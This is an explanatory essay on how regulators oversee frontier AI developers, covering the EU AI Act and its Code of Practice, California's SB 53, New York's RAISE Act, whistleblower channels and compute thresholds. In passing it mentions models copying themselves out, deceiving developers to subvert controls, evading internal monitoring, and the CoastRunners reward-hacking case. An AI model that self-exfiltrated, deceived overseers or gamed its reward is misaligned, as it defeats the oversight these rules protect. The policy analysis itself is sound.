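# Writing rules for frontier AI companies from outside: what regulators can know, and what happens when they know too little

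## What outsiders can and cannot see inside an AI company

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, codes and official practices that govern frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Much of what governments want to control happens on these companies' own computers before the public sees a product, and sometimes no product follows. The people who write and enforce the rules see part of that work and learn about the rest, if at all, mostly from the companies.

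### Regulating the company or the model

A law on AI can apply to a model, a use or a company. For example, a law might require safety tests for every model above a certain size, or require a bank to assess the software that decides on its loans. A firm-level rule covers how a company organises and conducts its work, such as how it vets new staff or what it checks before giving a model access to the company's systems.

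Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation at the frontier should rely mainly on firm-level rules. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.) They begin with the difficulty of defining which models a law covers. Lawmakers need a measurable proxy for danger, and they usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that gets much of its strength from working through a question at length before answering, which uses compute each time the model is run. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether work repeated after a failed run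 should count twice, or whether the compute used to generate training data should count at all.

A law could name dangerous abilities directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that such abilities, if they arise, will probably do so during training, when they are hardest to measure. A company whose duties begin once it finds a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look for one.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer may protect an algorithmic secret poorly and lose it to a foreign state, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal check that guarded against both. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a strong autonomous agent that lacks certain knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. A regulator who judged each model separately could approve both.

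Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a trigger that covers anyone spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies and budgets change more slowly than models do, and officials without technical training can follow them. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but American law already has ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms involved, this would be easy to spot. The harder objection is that spending is also a proxy, and it works well only while dangerous abilities are expensive to build. They may become cheap enough for small companies to build, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer to that.

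Their argument about which duties to impose is stronger than their argument about what should trigger regulation, and doesn't depend on it. A statute could select companies by their largest training run and still regulate how they handle secrets, staff and internal systems. But these practices are harder for outsiders to see. Many models eventually go on sale, and anyone can then test them, but the public can't test staff vetting or internal committees in the same way.

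### What happens out of view

Internal practice is what a developer does out of public view. In training, engineers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. In testing, staff and contractors look for dangerous abilities and attack the model's safeguards (red-teaming). Security protects the weights from theft, since anyone with a copy has the model. Monitoring means recording and checking what AI agents do on the company's systems. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Internal deployment is the company's own use of a model, whether or not it sells that model. The company also decides whether, when and under what conditions to release a model.

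Internal deployment is the hardest of these to see. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model on sale leads to user reports, researchers' analyses and press coverage regardless of what the company discloses, while a model that only employees use leads to none. The internal model may also differ from the product. For research, developers often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs.

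Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can buy it too. The wider definition suits a regulator better, because under the narrow one a model stops counting once it goes on sale, even if its work inside the company continues unchanged.

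| Practice | What outsiders observe directly | What they learn only if the company tells them | What even the company may record poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How a released model behaves | Data, methods, compute, current and planned runs | What a half-trained model can do |
| Testing | Results of their own tests on released models | Internal results, near misses, tests of unreleased models | How far many small changes have put the last test out of date |
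| Security of weights | A theft or leak that becomes public | Access rules, staff vetting, breaches kept quiet | Copying or sabotage that nobody noticed |
| Monitoring of agents | Harm that reaches another organisation | What the monitoring covers, what it flags, how staff respond | Agent behaviour that the monitoring misses |
| Internal deployment | Almost nothing | Which models do which tasks, how long they run unattended, how much of their work a person reviews | The number of variants in use; when an experiment became routine |
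| Release decisions | Date and terms of release | The risk assessment behind the decision; models held back | Reasons that staff gave only in conversation |

Most of the third column follows two lists of what developers could report, one from *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) and the other from Charnock and colleagues. Outsiders tend to see agents directly after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack that OpenAI then traced to its own agents.

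The last column is more conjectural. Part of the reasoning for it comes from Kwon and Casper, who argue from how internal systems change and offer no inventory of any company's files. Customers want a stable version of a model, but employees can do without one, so a company can continually retrain an internal model, split it into variants and connect it to other models, with no natural point at which to stop and assess it. Staff may come to depend on an experimental model without anyone having decided to deploy it, so even an honest company may be unable to say when it was deployed.

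### Files, and what never reaches a file

Information asymmetry means that a company knows things relevant to a rule that the regulator does not. Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about their particular circumstances, much of it never written down. The economist Friedrich Hayek based an argument against central planning on it.

Meat inspection shows the difference between information a regulator can demand and information it would not know to ask for. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the traditional "poke and sniff" method, in which American government inspectors looked at carcasses and smelled them. Bacteria are difficult to detect that way. A plant that swabs its machines and keeps the results has information the inspector lacks, but the inspector can demand those records. If a cleaner has noticed that one conveyor never quite dries after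 the night shift, and nobody has written it down, the inspector would not know to ask about it.

Charnock and colleagues cite a disclosure in which OpenAI stated that its research team "used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. Employees can know how long the agent ran unattended and who checked its changes, while outsiders have only OpenAI's statement. Some of what the engineers learned, such as which of the agent's repairs to distrust, may not be written down anywhere.

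AI companies do not know everything about themselves either. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. He brought skill and a fresh perspective, but he needed access to use them.

Even if a company hands over its model with the papers and logs, the recipient may still lack the people, computing power or software tools to make sense of them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, identifies seven sources of asymmetry: the model, data, documentation, logs of use, expertise, compute and infrastructure. Documentation gives insights that are hard to infer from anything else, which is why companies treat it as highly confidential.

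### One duty, written three ways

How much a regulator needs to know depends on the form of the rule. A prescriptive rule requires a company to take a specific measure. An outcome rule requires a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires the company to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling a risk. Coglianese and Lazer link each form to a stage of a firm's work. They link prescriptive rules, which they call "technology-based", to acting, outcome rules, which they call "performance-based", to output, and management-based rules to planning.

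Take the duty to monitor AI agents inside the company. In illustrative wording, which comes from no statute, it could read:

- Prescriptive: the developer shall log every command an agent issues on its systems, run an automated check on the log within an hour, and have an employee review every alert within a day.
- Outcome: the developer shall detect and stop, within ten minutes, any agent that acts beyond its permissions.
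- Management-based: the developer shall identify how its agents could cause harm inside the company, write a plan for detecting and stopping them, test the plan, follow it, and keep records for inspection.

To write the prescriptive version well, a regulator must know that logs and hourly checks catch misbehaving agents at every developer and will still do so next year. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, consider this too much to expect for most AI, because the technology is so varied and changes so fast. Enforcement is comparatively easy, since an inspector can see whether the logs exist, but their existence doesn't show that they are useful.

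Under the outcome version, the regulator doesn't have to choose a method, but somebody has to measure the result. That is hard here because the breaches that count are the ones nobody detected, so a company with no monitoring could report a perfect record. A regulator could plant test cases and see whether the company catches them, but this requires access to the company's systems and a good idea of what misbehaviour looks like.

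Under management-based regulation, the regulator must be able to tell a sound plan from one that only looks plausible, and to find out whether staff follow it. It does not need to know the right method or measure results. Coglianese and Lazer favour this form where results are hard to measure and firms differ from one another or their technology keeps changing. They add that although firms usually know better than government how to control their own risks, they have no automatic motive to spend money on doing so or to share what they know, so the benefits are only potential. The details of the mandate also matter a lot. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, required firms to write plans for reducing their use of the chemicals but not to carry out the plans.

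Coglianese and Crum extend the case to AI largely because its uses vary so widely, from self-driving cars to hiring software. This reason is weaker for frontier developers, since a handful of companies do broadly similar work. For them, the argument rests instead on the pace of change and the difficulty of measuring results. That leaves room for prescriptive rules on matters that don't change quickly, and Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules where a known problem has a clear remedy.

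### How outsiders find out

The easiest sources to use are the documents developers publish, including the reports that accompany new models and the safety frameworks that describe how developers assess and limit severe risks. Checking these documents is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and no standard external audit existed.

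A regulator can also make a request for information, a formal demand that a company supply documents or answers. Under one American proposal that Kwon and Casper examine, such a request could cover even code and model weights. But they see the process as circular, because officials must already know which company to ask and what to ask about, and they have no sign that an internal system exists.

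An audit is an outside party's check of a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard, while an inspection is officials' own direct examination of the company. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. AI developers have given government testers some access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American officials non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for misuse, and the companies used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen their safeguards.

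Incident reports come after a failure and contain little about the company's day-to-day operations beforehand. A whistleblower can describe those operations, including things no document records, but must first recognise the problem, understand why a regulator would care, and accept the risk to their career.

Developers have reasons besides embarrassment to withhold information. Details of internal use may reveal trade secrets, and details of monitoring could help an attacker, or a model working against its developer's intentions, evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose high-level summaries for the public and fuller material for regulators and trusted third parties. Kolt and colleagues would likewise share information about training only with government. This arrangement works only if the intended recipients actually get the fuller material. As Kwon and Casper read the laws in California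 and New York, regulators there receive summaries of internal risk assessments without the underlying data and cannot independently verify them.

Several kinds of evidence show how rules work under these conditions. Legal texts set out what regulators may demand, and comparing them with company practice shows where their wording fails to cover what companies do. Economic theory covers firms that know more than their regulators, while trials and statistics from other industries measure what inspections, audits and plans that companies write themselves achieve. Other evidence comes from inquiries into failures at closely supervised companies and from international inspectors' searches for undeclared activity. The most direct evidence comes from the AI industry and covers how far developers follow their own published rules, what happened when governments acted against individual companies, and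 what outsiders reported after working inside AI companies.

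## What current laws let regulators demand, and who writes the detail

The European Union and California have the most developed rules now in force for frontier developers. In both places, officials set the topics a developer must cover, the deadlines and the penalties, but the developer writes most of the safety rules it must follow. When officials doubt a developer's account, California relies mainly on documents that the developer publishes or sends in, while the EU can also demand access to the model.

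### Who writes the European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The company that puts such a model on the European market is its provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, summarized providers' basic duties under Article 53 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

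Article 55 of the AI Act adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, with methods "reflecting the state of the art". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and keep "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" around the model and the machines that hold it. The article contains no numbers and names no method, so someone else has to decide what is adequate.

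Much of that job falls to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, developed it with providers and other interested parties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter. Each signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. Every signatory must address four risks named in the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

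The Code is vague about some things, but it sets precise deadlines for reporting incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, lists them. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution, and keep its records for at least five years.

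On security, by contrast, the signatory sets its own goal by naming the kinds of attacker it will keep away from its models. The Code requires this goal to cover at least non-state outsiders and company insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The signatory then chooses measures adequate to meet it. This suits a regulator with limited knowledge of the company. An official can check that a report arrived by the fifth day without knowing anything about the company's computers, but would need to know a great deal about them to specify the right defences.

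Under the Code, a signatory should also engage qualified, independent outside evaluators for each new model and give them enough time, computing power and documentation. The Code recommends at least twenty business days before release. Access may extend to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards, as far as security allows. The word "may" leaves the signatory some room to argue over this access. A signatory can also do without outside evaluators for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

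Companies don't have to sign the Code. A provider that declines, as Meta did, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying with the Act. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines suggesting that the provider could, for instance, compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The guidelines also warn that such providers may receive more requests for information and model access than signatories, because the AI Office will understand less about what they do.

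A company that follows a code of practice under the EU's AI Act can still be found in breach of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. A recital in its explanatory preamble describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they carry no presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a company following a text complies with the law. European technical standards would carry that presumption for the duties they cover. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding either. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Until a court rules or a standard appears, each company and the AI Office have to work out between them what "adequate" requires.

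### From a question to a fine

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. National authorities handle most of the products built on those models. The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers where those discussions fall short.

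The European Commission's first formal step is to request information under *Article 91* of the Act. It can ask for the documents a provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines. The provider must supply what the Commission asks for. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt a request when it needs information for its work. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq.

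This power is broad, but officials still have to specify what they want, so Kwon and Casper's complaint that a regulator must already know what to ask applies here too. As a partial remedy, Christoph (2026) suggests in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that officials ask every signatory how it is meeting its commitments before anything has gone wrong. Officials need no prior suspicion to ask routine questions, and comparing the answers could show them which company has left something out, though they would still miss a practice that every company leaves out.

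If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, so a company can't prevent an evaluation just by filing complete paperwork. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

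On 20 July 2026, the Commission clarified how much access that means when it adopted the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access may cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It may include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must ensure that technical limits don't materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where the integrity or confidentiality of the work requires it. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' questions, work out what they suspected, and prepare the model for the next round.

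The Commission must also consider whether an expert is independent of the companies. It looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule might leave few candidates, since Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate frontier models as thin. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

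These powers are strong for examining a model but less suited to examining a company, because even an evaluator with an employee's access to the weights won't learn why managers overruled a safety team. To examine a company, the AI Office has to rely on requests for information and on a "structured dialogue", in which it can ask about internal testing, safeguards and procedures.

The regulator also needs staff who can use what it obtains. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that found the projected staffing inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

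Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to fix breaches of the basic documentation duties without evaluating the model first. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act uses the word "request" for all of these, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one.

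The company may write the rule even at this late stage. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer changes in behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. Officials then don't have to design a remedy for systems they know less well than the company does, but they still have to judge whether the company's offer is good enough.

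The last step is a fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. The same cap applies whether the company broke the underlying rules, ignored or misled a request for information, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to carry out a measure. If the cap for refusing information or access were lower, a company with something serious to hide would do better to stay silent and pay the smaller fine. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1 per cent for these refusals, but the official text contains no such cap.

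To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It first sends preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported that an earlier draft allowed 14 days. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

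All of this could take longer than the useful life of a model. In urgent cases, the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and an infringement must appear likely at first sight. Such an order would stop a release in Europe but do little about a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California.

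### Requests a company may decline

European officials have a second set of powers, which apply to AI systems. The Act calls the trained network a model and a chatbot built on it a system. The AI Office supervises systems whose maker also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 75a, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, allows two kinds of request for these systems.

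A company does not have to answer a simple request. If it does, its answer must be correct and not misleading, and the AI Office can fine it for falsehoods. A company must answer a request made by decision, though it can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision. It then risks a fine for an incomplete answer as well as for a false one. Article 75c, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments, which build up until the company complies.

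Suppose the AI Office asks which safeguards a chatbot has, and the company truthfully describes four but leaves out that it disabled a fifth. The omission alone would be grounds for a fine if the AI Office had requested the information by decision, but after a simple request it would be grounds only if it made the answer misleading. An official who doesn't know what the company's files contain has more trouble spotting an omission than a lie that other evidence contradicts, so the compulsory form is especially useful to a regulator who knows little.

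Requests about models have no voluntary version, because a provider must answer any request under Article 91. But the powers over systems are stronger in another respect. Inspectors can enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, question staff and record the answers, and seal rooms. They can call on national police if someone obstructs them, and need a judge's authorisation where national law requires it. Articles 91 and 92 contain no equivalent power for models. Inspecting a developer's chatbot might reveal a good deal about the underlying model, but the power covers only premises inside the EU, and American developers do much of their work elsewhere.

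### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large developers and have heavier duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties, secures unreleased model weights, and handles several other matters. If it doesn't follow the framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

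This gives legal force to promises that companies once made voluntarily, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that writes "two employees must approve every transfer of model weights" breaks the law the first time one employee approves a transfer alone, while a breach of "we apply appropriate controls to transfers" is hard to prove. The statute lists the topics a framework must cover, so a developer can't leave out security, but a brief and cautious treatment may be enough to comply. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks but is otherwise quite similar, according to Kodama and Chen.

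California is unusual in expressly covering internal deployment. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of whether their own use of their frontier models could lead to a catastrophe. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Officials don't get the underlying data, so how much they learn depends on how thorough the assessments are, which is largely up to the developer.

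Every frontier developer in California, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. These include deaths or injuries from loss of control or from stolen weights, and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls. Deception that a company deliberately provokes in a test doesn't count. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. In both Europe and California, companies can report only the incidents they notice, and a shorter deadline doesn't change that.

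A $1 million penalty is small for these companies, since even one with revenue of $500 million would lose only 0.2 per cent of it. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine, by driving away customers and staff. Still, the gap between California's penalties and Europe's is large enough to affect how much effort a company puts into answering each regulator.

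Some American state measures would have independent auditors check AI companies. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with independent verifiers and a register of auditors. Auditors could see records that state regulators never receive. But if they audit a company against its own framework, they can establish that staff followed the framework without establishing that it was adequate.

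### Rules from the White House

Outsiders have trouble seeing the federal rules themselves. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security, on 2 June 2026. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* (2026), a software vendor's summary of reporting by TechTimes, describes a classified process for testing frontier models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI reportedly helped set the thresholds that determine which models the government reviews.

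The government finished a framework for these reviews on 1 August and reportedly showed it only to selected companies, leaving out many smaller developers and developers of open models. More than 25 organisations from across the political spectrum have asked the White House to publish it, according to AllMind's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, an investors' summary of an article in The Next Web. Both accounts are second-hand, and they conflict on whether companies must take part. Enterprise DNA describes the review as mandatory, while AllMind describes the framework as voluntary.

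The government has good reason to consult the companies, which know more than anyone else about what their models can do. It may also have good reason to keep some tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them. Neither reason justifies showing the framework to a few large companies but not to their smaller competitors. Secrecy also stops independent researchers from checking whether the government should have reviewed a particular model, or whether the companies influenced the thresholds in their own favour.

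A separate agreement followed in September. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

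### The regimes compared

| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Who writes the detail | What the company reveals, and to whom | If it doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; Commission enforcing since 2 August 2026 | The Code sets topics, deadlines and some minimums; the company writes its framework | Framework, model reports and incidents to the AI Office; further information and model access on request | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall of the model |
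| California SB 53 | In force | The company, on topics the statute lists | Framework to the public; incidents and summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The company, in more detail than in California | Much as in California, with incidents reported in 72 hours | Civil penalties |
| Federal review before release | Reportedly complete since 1 August 2026; unpublished | Government, with large developers | Models for testing before release | Unclear; accounts differ on whether review is voluntary |
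| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | The company | Internal controls open to an external auditor | No legal penalty |

The rules in Europe, California and New York are mostly management-based. They are stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, because a frontier developer must do what its plan describes. The prescriptive rules mainly cover procedures, such as reporting deadlines and how long to keep records. Neither the EU nor California sets a numerical limit on risk, which is understandable because nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model escapes control.

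Such rules depend on officials who can judge a plan and check that the developer's staff follow it. Europe has given its officials the legal power to attempt this, but not yet many people to do it. California's SB 53 gives officials less to work with, because the developer supplies both the plan and most of the evidence that it followed the plan. It is therefore crucial that those documents are honest. SB 53 penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but often only an employee could discover that a statement is false.

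### What employees can report, and to whom

The AI Office runs an online whistleblower tool for people who work with the providers of general-purpose models. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that engineers, contractors and compliance staff can write in any EU language through a secure inbox, then track the report and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. The follow-up questions matter because officials may not understand a first report well enough to act on it.

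Europe has two other channels, and neither is anonymous. Members of the public can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not about breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its provider has broken those duties. They may notice missing documentation or a change in the model's behaviour, but they cannot see what happens inside the provider.

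Employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation since August 2026. Someone on an American contract can use the whistleblower tool but doesn't get that protection. Signatories of the Code have promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers each year of the company's whistleblower policy.

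California gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing risk when they report activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own incident reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

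An older, more general California law protects other employees who report suspected legal violations. SB 53 widens that protection, because a developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law. But this added protection depends on what the company chose to write in its framework. For example, an engineer outside the risk team might learn that an agent has been running unattended for weeks with access to model weights. If the framework promises human review of such agents, she can report a violation. If it doesn't mention them, and no other law forbids the practice, neither SB 53 nor the older law clearly protects her.

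## Where the wording of the rules misses what companies do

An engineer's legal protection can depend on one sentence in her employer's framework. The wording of the laws matters more, because it determines which companies, models and activities the rules cover. Legal researchers have read these laws closely to find dangerous things a company could do that the wording doesn't cover.

### How a rule comes to miss its purpose

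The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. Its article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows the idea from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to set up. The AI learned to drive in circles and kept collecting the same bonuses while crashing into other boats, and it never finished the course.

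A legal proxy can cover too much or too little. LawAI uses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it covers too much, because it also keeps out electric cars. It covers too little if the purpose is to stop loud music, since people can still carry speakers into the park. We have to know what the ban is for to judge whether "vehicle" is a good choice of word.

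America's Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered too little. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, so it added royalties to the price of machines that made digital copies of music. But the law's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A few years later, the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, for ignoring the law. A federal appeals court found that the law didn't apply, because the Rio copied music from a hard drive. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could escape the law by passing music through a computer. Digital tape recorders never caught on, and the law was obsolete within six years.

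LawAI argues that this happens often with new technology. A handful of selected failures can't show how often it happens, but they are more useful for understanding why. Congress described one machine in great detail and guessed wrong about which machine people would buy.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

The EU and California both use training compute to pick out the models that need the most attention. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is ten times that, at 10²⁶. Each threshold is a proxy for, roughly, a model capable enough to cause grave harm.

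The drafters couldn't measure that directly. Even developers poorly understand how frontier models work, and nobody can reliably predict from a model's design what it will be able to do. Compute is much easier to estimate. A developer has to plan and pay for it, so the developer knows roughly how much a model will take before training begins. LawAI, writing about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, considered a proxy of this kind almost certainly necessary. The order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations before California did, and set a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because its drafters thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field.

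The United States had tried something similar with supercomputers. In 1991, its export controls covered any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. Three more increases in 2000 brought it to 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. The government kept the measure until 2006. By LawAI's count, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

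Over time, a compute threshold for AI can become both too broad and too narrow. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers can cross the threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so capable models can fall below it. Together, these changes cut the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. A model that needs 8 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶ in three years, and after that it would fall outside California's definition.

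Newer methods also weaken the proxy by getting more of a model's ability from outside its main training run. Models like OpenAI's o1 get some of their ability from compute used while answering, which doesn't count as training. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan found it unclear, among other things, whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total.

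The EU's threshold is more flexible than California's because it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose that risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does. But to designate a model below the threshold, officials need evidence of what it can do, and they chose a compute threshold because such evidence is hard to get.

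### The case for a rough rule

A rough rule that officials can check may work better than an accurate one they can't. LawAI takes its example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compared a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit with an instruction to drive safely. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40, so the limit is wrong in many cases. But drivers know what it requires, and police can enforce it without arguing about each driver's skill.

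This is a good defence of compute thresholds, but it has limits. Police measure a car's speed themselves, whereas a regulator usually gets the compute figure from the developer. An official could compare the figure with the company's chips and electricity bills, but that takes access and expertise. The supercomputer controls were also easy to check, but that didn't help once clusters made one machine's speed a poor measure of the danger. Companies may also neglect whatever a rule doesn't measure, a problem economists have studied in detail.

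LawAI recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the rule still serves that purpose, and let agencies update thresholds quickly. It admits that agencies often treat reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence on whether statements of purpose help. Chip exports provide the best example of quick updating. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to fit the rules and kept selling them there. In October 2023, the department banned the modified chips too, and the new rule took effect in less than a week. But the second rule came a year after the first, and Nvidia was selling the chips openly, which gave officials an advantage that AI regulators often lack.

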